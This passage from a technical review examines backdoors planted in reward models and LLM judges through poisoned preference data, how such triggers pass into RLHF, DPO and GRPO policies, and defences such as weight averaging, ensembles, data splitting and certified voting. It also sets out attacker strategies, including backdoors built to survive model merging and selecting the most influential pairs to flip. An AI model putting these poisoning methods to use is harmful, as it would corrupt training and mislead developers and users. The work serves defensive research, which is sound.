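Clean comparisons don't directly change b, the bonus that a response-side trigger adds to a score, because neither answer contains the trigger. Regularization could still slowly shrink b. Weight decay, for example, multiplies every weight by slightly less than 1 at each training step. At a learning rate of 0.00001 and a decay setting of 0.1, the factor is 0.999999, so 10,000 steps would reduce b by about 1%.

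The other possibility is drift. In a real network, the weights used to recognise the trigger are also used for other tasks, so training on clean data changes them and may damage the backdoor by accident. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and Tong and colleagues give it as their reason for trying the method. Because the damage isn't targeted at the backdoor, other abilities may suffer too.

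Tong and colleagues tested three remedies on the judge that had given 93.8% of the attacker's answers the top mark: adding five worked examples with written reasoning to its prompt, fine-tuning it further on clean data, and averaging its weights with those of another judge.

| Remedy | Top marks | Mean mark | Clean accuracy |
|--|--|--|--|
| None | 93.8% | 4.90 | 45.0% |
| Worked examples | 75.0% | 4.65 | 25.0% |
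| Clean fine-tuning | 6.25% | 2.79 | 35.0% |
| Weight averaging | 0% | 1.62 | 53.8% |

Clean fine-tuning looks better in the first column than in the second. An unpoisoned judge gave such answers a mean mark of 1.51, so more than a third of the inflation remained. A policy trained with the marks as rewards could still gain from the trigger. Clean accuracy also fell by 10 to 14 points at all three levels of access that Tong and colleagues tested, which fits the idea that fine-tuning makes the model forget useful learning along with the backdoor.

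The worked examples did even less to remove the backdoor from the judge that picks the better of two answers. The attacker's model still won 93.8% of the time, down from 95.0%. The judge's clean accuracy rose from 53.8% to 85.0%, so a developer who checked only clean accuracy would have thought the judge was repaired.

Tong and colleagues also tried two filters that look for suspicious words in the judge's input. One searches for words that make a text less predictable. It flagged 94% of the inputs with the rare word, but also 83% of those without it. The other searches for abrupt changes in the judge's internal states. It flagged none of the inputs with the rare word and 20% of the clean ones.

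### Averaging two poisoned judges

Weight averaging gave the best result in the table, which is surprising because both judges were poisoned. One was trained to score answers and the other to choose between two. Tong and colleagues fine-tuned both from the same Mistral model and weighted them equally in the average.

A simple linear network shows why one might expect the backdoor to survive. Li, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Defending against Backdoor Attacks via Module Switching*, analyse a network that multiplies its input by a matrix W1 and then by a matrix W2. Fine-tuning on poisoned data changes these by ΔW1 and ΔW2. Leaving out the small product of the two changes, the backdoor adds

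B = W2·ΔW1 + ΔW2·W1

to the network's overall effect. Averaging models i and j leaves (Bi + Bj)/2. If only model i has a backdoor, half of it remains. If both have the same backdoor, all of it remains.

Partly similar backdoors fall in between. If we treat Bi and Bj as arrows of equal length, the average keeps a share of (1 + s)/2 of each backdoor along its own direction, where s is the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. With s = 0.4, the average keeps 70%.

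Tong and colleagues attribute their result to dilution. They cite earlier work on image models, in which the internal features of triggered inputs cluster together when the poisoned model has a large weight in the average and disperse as that weight falls. This explanation assumes that only one model is poisoned. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that both of their models were poisoned and say they chose equal weights for that reason, but they don't explain why the two backdoors did not reinforce each other.

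The judges' different tasks may be the reason. One judge's backdoor makes it write "5", and the other's makes it name the answer that contains the trigger. In *Backdoor Vectors*, Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) measured overlap between backdoors in image classifiers. They subtracted a clean model's weights from a backdoored model's and added the difference to another backdoored model. This greatly strengthened the other model's backdoor when the two attacks differed only in the random seed or the position of the trigger. It strengthened the backdoor less when the attacks had different target labels or came from different tasks.

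An appendix to Tong and colleagues' paper qualifies the 0% result. In the choice task, averaging removed only about half of the attack's effect. The attacker's wins fell from 95.0% to 58.8%, compared with 22.5% for a clean judge.

Halving the backdoor's strength could explain both results. In the choice task, the trigger raised the log-odds of a win from −1.2 to 2.9. Half of that rise would give a win rate of about 70%, somewhat above the 58.8% observed. In the marking task, a clean judge almost never gives these poor answers a 5. If it does so once in 100,000 times, the full backdoor has to raise the log-odds by 14 to reach 93.8%, and half of that rise produces a top mark only about 1% of the time. Nobody has measured the true starting rate, and a rate of one in 1,000 would leave 11%. But the calculation shows how the same dilution can appear to remove the backdoor in the marking task while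 only weakening it in the choice task.

Little of the marking backdoor seems to have remained, since the mean mark was 1.62 and the reference judge gave the same answers a mean of 1.61. None of the 80 answers received a top mark, so the true rate of top marks is probably below 4%.

A conventional reward model has no such threshold. Under the linear approximation, averaging it with a clean one would reduce a bonus of 4 to 2, which a policy could still earn. For a prompt-side trigger, suppose harmless answers score 2 higher than harmful ones in the clean model and 2 lower in the poisoned one. The two would tie in the averaged model, so the trigger would erase the preference for harmless answers instead of reversing it. No published study seems to have tested this, though the public poisoned and clean reward models would allow a test without new training.

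### Replications and attacks built for merging

The idea of averaging away a backdoor comes from Arora, He and colleagues (2024), in *Here's a Free Lunch*. They worked with text classifiers, mostly versions of the small language model BERT, and poisoned 20% of the training data. Li, Arora and colleagues later repeated the test with a larger model, RoBERTa. These are the results for a rare-word trigger when the backdoored classifier was averaged with one clean classifier:

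| Study | Task | Success before | Success after | Rate in a clean model |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| Arora and colleagues | Sentiment | 100% | 59.3% | 8.6% |
| Li, Arora and colleagues | Sentiment | 100% | 39.3% | 4.1% |
| Li, Arora and colleagues | Inference between sentences | 100% | 47.8% | 12.3% |
| Li, Arora and colleagues | News topics | 99.9% | 65.4% | 1.9% |

With two models, a large part of the backdoor survived even though one of them was clean. Using more models helped. When Arora and colleagues averaged a clean classifier with five backdoored ones, the rare word's success rate fell to 12.7%. Each of the five had a different kind of trigger, so only one of the six models contained any given backdoor. Their method assumes that the triggers differ, and they do not claim that it works when models share one. Li, Arora and colleagues report that averaging is less effective in that case, because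 several models with the same backdoor in effect count as one.

Averaging can also be less effective when the backdoored model was trained for longer than the clean one. When Arora and colleagues trained the backdoored classifier for nine passes over the data and the clean one for three, the attack still had a success rate of 67.3% after averaging, far higher than in their other combinations. A supplier of weights could exploit this by training the backdoor for longer than a customer is likely to train a clean model.

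Instead of averaging two models' weights, Li, Arora and colleagues propose building a new model from some components of one and the remaining components of the other. A backdoor often depends on several components working together, so mixing them may disable it. With one clean and one backdoored model, this lowered the rare-word trigger's success rate from 39.3% to 12.2% on sentiment, but only from 47.8% to 43.3% on inference and from 65.4% to 46.4% on news. The method needs 20 to 50 clean examples per class to choose between mixtures, and nobody appears to have tried it on a reward model.

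Other researchers have designed attacks to survive averaging. Pawlak and colleagues computed several differences between backdoored and clean weights, kept only the components whose sign was the same in every difference, and added those components together. The resulting backdoors survived averaging with nine clean image models better than earlier backdoors did. *Merge Hijacking* (2025) describes an attack on merged language models.

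*Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) reports that another such attack succeeded 91.7% of the time when two models were averaged and 87.5% with three, but only 16.7% with four and 0% with seven. All these figures are multiples of 1/24, so the test set was probably small, but the drop between three and four models is too large to be chance. This attack would work against a developer who averages two judges, as Tong and colleagues did.

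### What several runs have in common

Averaging models from different suppliers can dilute a backdoor that only one of them has. But a developer is more likely to average several reward models trained on the same comparisons. *WARM*, a 2024 paper by Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind, introduced this method to make reward models more reliable, not to remove backdoors.

Ramé and colleagues trained several reward models from one pre-trained language model on the same preference data, then averaged their weights. The runs differed in the order of the data, in settings such as the learning rate, and sometimes in the checkpoint they started from. Averaging works because the models stay close to their common starting point. When two models' weights were combined in a weighted average, the resulting model was at least as accurate as the same weighted average of their accuracies. In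 summarisation, a policy trained on the averaged reward model beat one trained on a single reward model 79.4% of the time.

The experiments on corrupted labels are the closest to poisoning. Every run memorises some of the wrong labels, but through different weights. Averaging the weights disrupts this memorisation and keeps what the runs have in common. Averaging the models' scores does not have this effect, because all the models have memorised the same wrong labels and agree on them.

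Every run probably learns a planted trigger, because it is a simple rule that explains hundreds of comparisons. Pawlak and colleagues found that backdoors from different seeds strongly reinforced one another. In the linear approximation, averaging ten runs shrinks an error that only one has memorised to a tenth of its size, but a bonus of 4 that all ten have learned stays at 4. WARM may therefore remove accidental errors and leave the backdoor, although results from image classifiers are only indirect evidence about reward models.

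### Combining scores

An ensemble keeps the reward models separate and combines their scores. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* tested two cautious ways to combine them: taking the lowest score any model gives, and taking the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. Both practically eliminated the tendency of best-of-N sampling to pick answers that a single reward model scores too highly. In some experiments a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, but these errors were not tied to a trigger.

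The protection against a backdoor depends on how many of the models have it. Take five reward models that otherwise agree, and suppose that a trigger in an answer changes the score by 4 points in some of them:

| Effect of the trigger | Change in mean | Change in median | Change in minimum |
|--|--|--|--|
| +4 in one model | +0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| −4 in one model | −0.8 | 0 | −4 |
| +4 in all five | +4 | +4 | +4 |

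Taking the minimum score across an ensemble protects against a trigger that raises an answer's score, but not against one that lowers a rival's. It also handles a trigger in the prompt badly. Suppose four models score the harmless answer 2 and the harmful one 0, and the trigger reverses the fifth model's scores. The minimum is then 0 for both answers, so a single poisoned model removes the gap between them. The median still puts the harmless answer 2 points ahead, and the mean puts it 1.2 points ahead.

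A penalty for disagreement among the reward models in an ensemble can turn a backdoor's bonus into a loss. If one model of five gives an answer with the trigger a bonus of 4, the mean score rises by 0.8 and the variance is 2.56. If the developer then subtracts half the variance, the answer scores 0.48 points lower than it would without the trigger. If all five models give the same bonus, there is no disagreement to penalize.

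The models' scores must also be on the same scale. The Bradley–Terry loss doesn't fix a model's zero point, so one model's scores could all lie 10 points below the others'. The minimum would then always be that model's score, and if that model were the poisoned one, the ensemble would offer no protection. Subtracting each model's average score on a common set of answers would solve this.

### Splitting the comparisons

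All five models will learn the backdoor if they train on the same poisoned data. A developer can avoid this by splitting the comparisons and training one reward model on each part.

Suppose a developer randomly divides Rando and Tramèr's 42,500 comparisons into ten parts and trains a reward model on each. Each part has 4,250 comparisons, about 21 of them poisoned, so the poisoning rate is still about 0.5%. If the backdoor's success depends on that rate, all ten models will be as badly affected as the original, and no way of combining them will help. If it depends on the number of poisoned comparisons, each model may be less affected, because it was trained on only a tenth as many.

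In the toy model of the trigger's weight, cutting the poisoned comparisons from 212 to 21 reduces the trigger's bonus only from 4.8 to 2.9, which would still outweigh most differences in quality. But real models seem to need a minimum number of poisoned examples. GPT-3.5 Turbo needed 50 to 90 before Souly and colleagues' German backdoor worked reliably at ordinary settings, so 21 might have too little effect to matter.

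Random division also ignores who wrote each comparison. A developer could use that information to put all of each annotator's comparisons in the same part. If one dishonest annotator wrote all 212 poisoned comparisons, one part would be 5% poisoned and the other nine would be clean. The median would then filter out the backdoor, whether its success depends on the number of poisoned comparisons or their share. Ten colluding annotators could still end up in different parts. The method also requires records of who wrote each comparison, which a public dataset may lack and downloaded weights never include.

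Each model in such an ensemble learns from less data, so it will probably judge ordinary answers less well. Scoring also takes ten times as much computation.

### Guarantees from a vote

Division into parts allows a mathematical guarantee. Let each model vote for one of several outcomes, such as which of two answers is better. Each training comparison belongs to one part, so changing one comparison can change at most one vote. In the worst case, the attacker takes that vote from the winner and gives it to the runner-up, which narrows the lead by 2. If the winner has V1 votes and the runner-up V2, the result is safe against k changed comparisons whenever

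V1 − V2 ≥ 2k + 1.

The guarantee makes no assumptions about triggers, labels, or whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned comparisons or their share of the data. It counts a model as compromised if its part of the data contains even one poisoned comparison.

Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, applied this to Anthropic's preference data. They divided the data into 20 parts and trained a policy on each with DPO, without reward models. The 20 policies then voted on each word fragment of an answer. A unanimous vote gives a lead of 20, so the guarantee can cover at most nine changed comparisons. With nine changes, it covered the first fragment of the answer for 46% of prompts with one small model, 23% with another and 10% with a third. A voting rule with run-offs raised these figures to 62%, 54% and 42%.

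Nine comparisons is far below the smallest attack that Rando and Tramèr tested. To guarantee a result against 212 changes, a developer would need at least 425 parts and a unanimous vote. Each part of their dataset would then contain 100 comparisons, which is very few for training a reward model.

Against an actual attack, the ensemble's vote did much better than its guarantee. Ghitu and Wicker used Fu and colleagues' method to poison 10% of the comparisons so that the policy would mention a chosen name or topic. They tried four targets on three models at two levels of randomness in the answers, and the ensemble lowered the attack's success rate in all 24 cases. In the worst one, the rate fell from 48.9% to 5.7%.

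The poisoning was spread over the whole dataset, so presumably about 10% of each part was poisoned too. If only the share of poisoned examples mattered, each of the 20 policies should have had about as strong a backdoor as the single policy. The drop may mean that the number of poisoned examples also matters, but the voting itself could explain it. A policy that mentions Tesla in 40% of its answers usually writes something else, so at any given word most of the 20 policies would probably vote against mentioning Tesla. Ghitu and Wicker compare the ensemble with a policy trained on all the data. Testing each of the 20 policies alone would show whether its backdoor was weaker.

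Speed is another obstacle. In a separate experiment with 500 parts, one answer took 150 seconds on a single graphics processor instead of 0.3. The slowdown would be smaller for a reward model, because the models need to vote only once to score each answer.

No one seems to have published a guarantee of this kind for a reward model. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) uses a different method to certify a very simple reward model, a weighted sum of features from a frozen BERT model, trained on helpfulness ratings. The paper considers an attacker who watches training and adapts the poison as it goes. Nothing comparable exists for a reward model with billions of fine-tuned weights.

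A less demanding alternative is to discard the comparisons that could do the most harm. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) removes the K comparisons with the greatest influence on training, or gives them less weight. The method relies on the fact that the loss's slopes for a label and its reverse have opposite signs and magnitudes that add up to 1, such as 0.27 and 0.73 at a gap of 1, so a flip changes the slope by the same amount at every gap. The damage from a flip therefore depends on the content of the comparison and not on the model's current scores, and a developer can estimate it without knowing which labels are false.

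Trimming the most influential comparisons is a defense suited to an attacker who flips the most influential labels to promote one target. It may do little against a trigger, because a backdoor does not need influential comparisons. In Rando and Tramèr's experiments, poisoning randomly chosen pairs worked about as well as poisoning the pairs with the widest gaps, so a developer who trimmed the most influential 1% of the data would probably leave most of the poisoned pairs in place.

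## Whether the backdoor passes to a policy trained on the rewards

A developer who fails to remove a backdoor from a reward model may still end up with a safe policy. During reinforcement learning, the reward model scores only the answers that the policy writes to the training prompts. Even a strong backdoor can therefore fail to reach the policy if the trigger never comes up in training, or if the policy never writes the kind of answer that the backdoor rewards.

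### The 5% result

Rando and Tramèr used PPO to train policies with 7 and 13 billion parameters against their poisoned 7B reward models. They then had each policy answer 224 prompts from the test set, with and without "SUDO" at the end of each prompt. A clean reward model scored the answers for harmfulness. They removed the trigger before scoring, so only the answers could affect the result.

| Comparisons poisoned | Policy training | Result |
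|--|--|--|
| 4%, random | PPO, one pass | No backdoor |
| 5%, random | PPO, one pass | Backdoor in both sizes |
| 10%, random | PPO, one pass | Stronger backdoor in both sizes |
| 3%, random | PPO, two passes | Backdoor, weaker than at 5% |
| 3%, murder only | PPO, one pass | Backdoor for murder, limited effect on other topics |
| 5% and 10%, random | Supervised fine-tuning only | No general backdoor |

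The reward model's rankings do not explain the change between 4% and 5%, because they were almost fully reversed at both rates: with the trigger present, its accuracy was 30.4% at 4% poisoning and 28.2% at 5%. Rando and Tramèr point to two other quantities that grow with the poisoning rate. These are the margin by which the reward model favours harmful answers and the number of the policy's training prompts on which those answers are rewarded, about 1,700 at 4% and 2,100 at 5%. Both grow gradually, so the exact threshold probably depends on the details of this training setup.

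The policies trained only by supervised fine-tuning on the same poisoned data learned a backdoor that did not generalize to new prompts and topics. Rando and Tramèr conclude that reinforcement learning makes the backdoor generalize.

As poisoning increased, the average score of the policies' answers to prompts without the trigger stayed about the same. But in several of the printed examples, both policies with 10% poisoning answered such prompts with only an ellipsis. A clean reward model may score an ellipsis as harmless, but a developer who read the answers would notice it.

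### The trigger has to be in the training prompts

All these results depend on the developer reusing the annotators' prompts, trigger included, when training the policy. If the developer used only fresh prompts, the reward model's reaction to "SUDO" would not affect the policy, however strong it was. Rando and Tramèr call the reuse of prompts a crucial assumption, which they took from Anthropic's 2022 description of its own procedure. A developer who mixed one old prompt with every nine fresh ones would cut the trigger's share of the prompts from 5% to 0.5%, far below any rate at which Rando and Tramèr saw a backdoor.

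A common trigger avoids this obstacle because new prompts will contain it too. In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) used questions beginning with "How" as the trigger. The attacker wanted longer answers, which cost users more when a provider charges by length. Their attack, RankPoison, only flips labels. It starts with the "How" questions where the annotator preferred the shorter answer, keeps the pairs whose two answers get similar scores from a clean reward model, and flips those that differ most in length.

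Researchers poisoned 5% of a public harmlessness dataset, trained a LLaMA-7B reward model on it, and then used that reward model to train a policy with PPO. The supervised fine-tuning data was clean, so the policy could have learned the backdoored behaviour only from the reward model.

| Measure | "How" questions, clean | "How" questions, poisoned | Other questions, clean | Other questions, poisoned |
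|--|--|--|--|--|
| Reward model scores the longer answer higher | 32.9% | 64.8% | 43.6% | 44.3% |
| Average length of the policy's answers, in tokens | 65.3 | 80.8 | 62.3 | 71.1 |
| Poisoned policy's answer is longer than the clean policy's | – | 70.15% | – | 54.37% |

The change in the reward model was almost entirely limited to "How" questions, but the policy's answers became 24% longer on those questions and 14% longer on all others. A policy that learns to write longer answers to some questions apparently does so for the rest as well. The share of harmful answers to the other questions also rose, from 8.5% to 14.3%, which a developer might notice.

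Wang and colleagues compared this with an attack that chose its "How" questions at random from those where the shorter answer had won. The reward model from the random attack scored the longer answer higher 58.6% of the time, up from 32.9%, but the policy's answers to "How" questions grew by less than two tokens. An attack can therefore seem fairly successful when judged by the reward model's scores and still have almost no effect on the policy.

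In the easiest published case, the attacker supplies the reward model and controls the prompts. In *BadGPT*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a policy to label film reviews "positive" or "negative". They poisoned 10% of a small reward model's training data, using the letters "cf" as the trigger, and then used PPO to train GPT-2 on prompts that contained it. The attack success rate was 97.2% in the reward model and 98.4% in the policy, with clean accuracy about one point lower than without the attack.

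The backdoor did not weaken between the reward model and the policy, but this task has only two sensible answers. Any policy will sometimes write "positive", so training quickly reinforces that word. Shi and colleagues do not report how often an unattacked policy gave the attacker's answer, but it presumably did so rarely, since it labelled 93.8% of reviews correctly.

### Rewards for answers the policy never writes

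Other tasks give the policy far more ways to answer, and the attacker's answer may be rare. If that answer scores b points above equally good alternatives, the optimal policy multiplies its odds by exp(b / β), where β is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. At β = 0.5, a prompt-side trigger that puts harmful answers 2 points ahead would raise their odds about 55 times. If the starting model answered 10% of such prompts harmfully, that rate would rise to 86%, but a rate of 0.1% would rise to only 5%. A starting model that already refuses reliably is therefore much harder to corrupt through its rewards.

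With a response-side trigger, the policy has to write the trigger itself to get the bonus. The next table uses a bonus of 4 points, which multiplies the odds of writing the trigger by about 3,000 at β = 0.5 and by almost 500 million at β = 0.2.

| Starting chance of writing the trigger | Optimum at β = 0.5 | Optimum at β = 0.2 | Expected occurrences in 100,000 answers |
|--|--|--|--|
| 1 in a billion | 0.0003% | 33% | 0.0001 |
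| 1 in a million | 0.3% | 99.8% | 0.1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 23% | over 99.9% | 10 |
| 1 in 100 | 97% | over 99.9% | 1,000 |

At β = 0.2, the formula predicts that a string which the starting model writes once in a million answers will end up in nearly all of them. But the formula gives the best possible policy, which a training run may not find. PPO learns from the answers that the policy samples, and 100,000 samples have only about a 10% chance of containing such a string even once. A 95% chance would take about 3 million samples. A bonus of 4 points, or even 400, has no effect on training until the string appears in a sample.

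Secret strings can be much rarer than one in a million. If a policy chose every token at random from a vocabulary of 32,000, a particular two-token string would appear at a given position about once in a billion tries. Real policies mostly avoid odd tokens. So a made-up word can work perfectly as a response-side trigger in a reward model and still be unlikely ever to reach the policy, unless something else teaches the policy to write it.

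A policy can discover that common phrases and punctuation are rewarded because it already writes them. The policy in Zhao and colleagues' collapsed run could write "Thought process:" from the start, so it found the judge's weakness without help. Wang and colleagues also planted a preference for exclamation marks, again by flipping 5% of the labels and without a trigger in the prompt. The rate of exclamation marks was 1.7% for the clean policy and 76.3% for the poisoned one. If these are shares of answers, the odds grew by a factor of about 190, which corresponds to b/β = 5.2. Even if the policy had found a one-in-a-million string, the same factor would raise its rate only to about one in 5,000.

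*From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) reports the same barrier in a defensive setting, where backdoored language models were trained to state their own triggers and rewarded for guesses that worked. Early in training, the models almost never produced a guess that earned a meaningful reward, and when one did, a single update was too weak to make similar guesses more likely. The paper's solution was to store good guesses and substitute them for 10% of the model's own samples at each step, which an attacker who can only poison comparisons cannot do.

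### Giving the policy a head start

An attacker can make it easier for the backdoor to pass to the policy by also poisoning the supervised fine-tuning data, which may take no extra effort. Many developers fine-tune the starting model on the preferred answers from the same comparisons that train the reward model, so a poisoned answer labelled as preferred ends up in both training sets.

Baumgärtner and colleagues used a pipeline of this kind. In their attack, a favourable or unfavourable mention of a chosen company or group in the response acts as the trigger and earns the bonus, so the prompt needs no trigger. They added 2,000 poisoned comparisons to the Anthropic data and 3,500 to the Reddit data. Answers with the wanted mentions also made up 2.3% and 5.1% of the fine-tuning examples, respectively, so the policy learned to produce such mentions before it was trained on any rewards.

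The experiment covered six targets, each with praise and with criticism, on both datasets, for a total of 24 attacks on a policy with 11 billion parameters. An attack counted as successful if the wanted mentions became more common over three rounds of best-of-32 training and reached at least 10% of the top-ranked answers. Eighteen attacks succeeded. In ten of the twelve attempts at praise, the wanted mention ended up in at least 95% of those answers, often when it was irrelevant to the question. None of the attempts at criticism reached 95%, and in five cases the mentions stayed at or below 3%.

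Criticism may have been so much harder to spread than praise because the policy learns only from the winner of best-of-32, which can turn a modest difference in pairwise comparisons into a large one. On the Anthropic data, the poisoned reward models ranked praise above the originally preferred answer 95.2% of the time and criticism 80.4% of the time. To win best-of-32, an answer has to beat 31 others. If those 31 comparisons were independent, praise would win all of them 22% of the time and criticism 0.1% of the time. They are not independent, because an answer that beats one rival is likely to beat others, so both true figures must be higher.

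Every attack succeeded when the fine-tuned model already mentioned the target in the wanted way more than 5.3% of the time. At that rate, 82% of prompts would have at least one such answer among the 32 samples. Baumgärtner and colleagues infer that an attacker who could poison only the reward model would probably need a target that the clean policy mentions at least that often. They did not run that attack, and they do not claim that every attack below 5.3% fails.

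They did simulate the opposite case by letting a clean reward model choose among the poisoned policies' answers. In the early rounds, the clean model seldom picked the mentions the attacker wanted, although the poisoned one preferred them. It picked them often only once they had become the majority. They therefore recommend taking the fine-tuning data and the comparisons from different sources, so that one attacker is less likely to reach both.

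Sanderson and colleagues found a similar dependence with a prompt-side trigger, the sentence "I need an honest answer, no games." Their fine-tuning data included 4,500 harmful requests paired with refusals. They added the trigger to 90 of those requests (2%) and replaced their refusals with harmful answers. The fine-tuned models then answered over 90% of new harmful requests that contained the trigger. PPO with a clean reward model brought that rate close to zero, but when 5% of the reward model's training comparisons were poisoned, the backdoor survived PPO in the three larger models.

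In this experiment the poisoned reward model preserved a backdoor that supervised training had planted. Poisoning the reward model alone did almost nothing, even at the 5% that had been enough for Rando and Tramèr. The exploration argument may explain this, since a model trained on thousands of refusals rarely writes a harmful answer that a poisoned reward model could reinforce. Rando and Tramèr's starting models had learned from ordinary conversations, some of them poisoned, and were noticeably less harmless before PPO than after it. Rando and Tramèr report no separate results for the version of their attack with clean fine-tuning data.

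It is also unclear which model produced Sanderson and colleagues' negative result. The chart of that result is labeled with the name of the smallest model, which, according to the text, resisted even the combined attack. If the label is right, the chart doesn't show that the larger models would resist a poisoned reward model alone.

The two studies also disagree about supervised fine-tuning. Sanderson and colleagues produced a general backdoor with 90 examples, while Rando and Tramèr found no general backdoor with 5% or 10% of the data poisoned. The content of the examples may explain the difference. The 90 answers complied fully with explicit requests. In the Anthropic data, the answer that an attacker promotes by flipping the label is often barely worse than the other. In one of their own poisoned comparisons that Sanderson and colleagues print, the supposedly harmful answer only remarks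 that the question is serious.

### Training directly on the comparisons

DPO removes the need for exploration because the policy trains on the answers in the comparisons, so it can learn from texts it would never have written. This should make backdoors easier to plant, and several experiments support this.

*Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) used the same harmlessness data and trigger position, the end of the prompt, as Rando and Tramèr. It compared random poisoning with an attack that first trains a clean DPO policy, then flips the pairs where that policy most strongly favours the preferred answer. The table shows the average harmfulness, rated by GPT-4 from 1 to 5, of a Llama 2 7B policy's answers when the trigger was present.

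| Poisoning rate | Random, 2 passes | Selected, 2 passes | Random, 5 passes | Selected, 5 passes |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| 0.1% | 1.99 | 1.79 | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 1.99 | 2.09 | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 1.98 | 2.50 | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 2.45 | 4.18 | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 3.98 | 2.93 | 4.32 |

Pathmanathan and colleagues conclude that poisoning 0.5% of the preference pairs is enough to backdoor a DPO policy. Their table supports this when the poisoned pairs are selected rather than random and training makes five passes over the data. Under those conditions, 0.5% did as much damage as random poisoning at 4%. After two passes, it had hardly any effect. With random poisoning, DPO needed 4% to 5%, about the same as PPO, so the low figure depends as much on how the pairs were selected as on DPO.

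An ordinary annotator could not use that method because it requires the whole dataset and a trained policy of the same kind. The best pairs also differ from model to model. Llama's top pairs had almost no overlap with those for Mistral and Gemma, which shared 22% of theirs with each other.

Rando and Tramèr tried this kind of selection on their reward models and found no consistent advantage. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that the two stages of RLHF weaken an efficient attack. DPO trains the policy directly on the flipped pairs, whereas with PPO they train the reward model, and the policy then learns from different answers. Pathmanathan and colleagues also found that a lower β made DPO policies easier to poison, as the exponential formula predicts.

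In Sanderson and colleagues' experiments, poisoning a randomly chosen 2% of the comparisons was enough to produce a 100% success rate in a Qwen policy with 1.7 billion parameters, the same model that resisted the attack through PPO. Poisoning 1.5% gave a rate of 92.8%. Poisoning 1% of the comparisons and 0.5% of the refusals in the fine-tuning data together gave 100% again.

They describe the last two attacks as having the same budget, but the percentages are of datasets of different sizes. If they used all of the roughly 42,500 comparisons in the Anthropic harmlessness data, 1.5% is about 640 comparisons, while the combined attack needs about 425 comparisons and 22 fine-tuning examples. Splitting the poison between the two stages was therefore more efficient than they say. Dutta and colleagues also poisoned both stages, so the high success rates of their angry remarks cannot be credited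 to DPO alone.

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors in Large Language Model Alignment*, Baumann (2024) extended the same kind of attack to three methods related to DPO (identity preference optimization, Kahneman–Tversky optimization and odds ratio preference optimization) and questioned the robustness of all three.

### Learning a preference without acting on it

The DPO experiment in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, which used 10% poisoning to teach a negative stance towards AI, goes against this pattern. After training, Pythia assigned the attacker's answer the higher probability in 98.7% of poisoned pairs, up from 6.5%, and Qwen did so in 99.6%, up from 1.3%. But on new prompts about AI, the share of negative answers rose from 1% to only 30% for Pythia and 7% for Qwen.

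The researchers suggest that DPO trains a relative preference and does not directly make the preferred answer more likely. For example, suppose that the policy starts with a log-probability of −60 for the attacker's answer and −50 for the rejected one, and that training changes these to −65 and −85. The attacker's answer has gone from 10 below the rejected one to 20 above it, a change of 30. At β = 0.1, this becomes a difference of 3 in the DPO loss, which gives the attacker's label a probability of 95%. But the policy is now about 150 times less likely to write the attacker's answer. The probability lost by both answers has gone to other texts, which are not part of the comparison.

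This may also explain why DPO worked so well for Sanderson and colleagues. A policy's main options for a harmful request are to refuse or comply, so training that makes refusals less likely when the trigger is present leaves compliance as the obvious alternative. But a question about AI has many possible answers, and a policy that moves away from one neutral answer can write another neutral one.

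The training setup may also have mattered. The BenchDoor researchers trained for only one pass and started from public models that others had fine-tuned, so no earlier stage of training helped the attack.

The paper also measures the policy's preferences on the pairs used for training, but its behaviour on new prompts. A policy could memorise the training pairs without learning a general dislike of AI. Testing its preferences on new pairs would show whether it failed to generalise or failed to act on a general preference, but the paper does not report such a test.

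### Newer training algorithms

Most of the experiments with a separate reward model used PPO or best-of-N. Many developers now use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to each prompt and judges each one against the rest of its group. *Backdoors in RLVR* gives the usual formula:

advantage of an answer = (its reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation.

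Each update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a group has eight answers of equal quality, and one contains a response-side trigger that adds a bonus to its reward. That answer's advantage is about 2.6 whether the bonus is 1 point or 100, because the standard deviation grows with the bonus. This limits the effect of a very large bonus on one update, but it also magnifies a small one. If none of the eight answers contains the trigger, the update carries no information about it.

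The same holds for a prompt-side trigger when all eight answers are refusals. A policy that complies with 1% of such prompts would produce at least one harmful answer in only about 8% of groups of eight.

Sanderson and colleagues left GRPO out of their experiments, arguing that it uses rule-based rewards and so can't be affected by poisoned comparisons. GRPO is often used with such rewards, but it only requires a number for each answer, which can also come from a learned model. In *From Poisoned to Aware*, for example, the reward depended partly on a language model's judgments. No published experiment seems to have trained a policy with GRPO on the scores of a deliberately backdoored reward model, or used the reasoning reward models that NVIDIA and DeepSeek describe.

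The closest evidence comes from *Backdoors in RLVR*, in which the attacker poisons the prompts and leaves the rule-based checker alone. Each poisoned prompt combines a task that the checker can mark with a harmful request, so a policy that refuses also loses the reward for the task. The researchers observed that safety-trained models still occasionally write harmful answers if sampled often enough. They selected prompts that other models sometimes complied with and sometimes refused, because GRPO learns only from differences in reward within a group of answers to the same prompt.

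A Llama policy with 8 billion parameters, trained on about 8,000 mathematics problems and 200 such prompts, gave harmful answers to 75.7% of test requests that contained the trigger, compared with 10.7% for a policy trained on the mathematics problems alone. Exploration was not an obstacle here because the attacker had chosen prompts that already produced the desired behaviour.

The experiment also offers evidence on whether the number or the share of poisoned examples matters. The researchers trained five policies on the 200 prompts alone and five on the mixture, in which poisoned prompts made up about 2%. In every case, the success rate was between 0.6 and 3.8 percentage points higher with the mixture. Forty times as much clean data did not weaken the backdoor, which suggests that the number matters more than the share in this kind of training. Rando and Tramèr's two-pass experiment had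 suggested the opposite. Their policy was trained on about 2,550 poisoned prompts, counting repeats, and had a weaker backdoor than one trained on 2,100 that made up a larger share of its data. But they had also trained the first policy's reward model on fewer poisoned comparisons, so its preference for harmful answers was already weaker.

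## Policies with hidden conditional objectives

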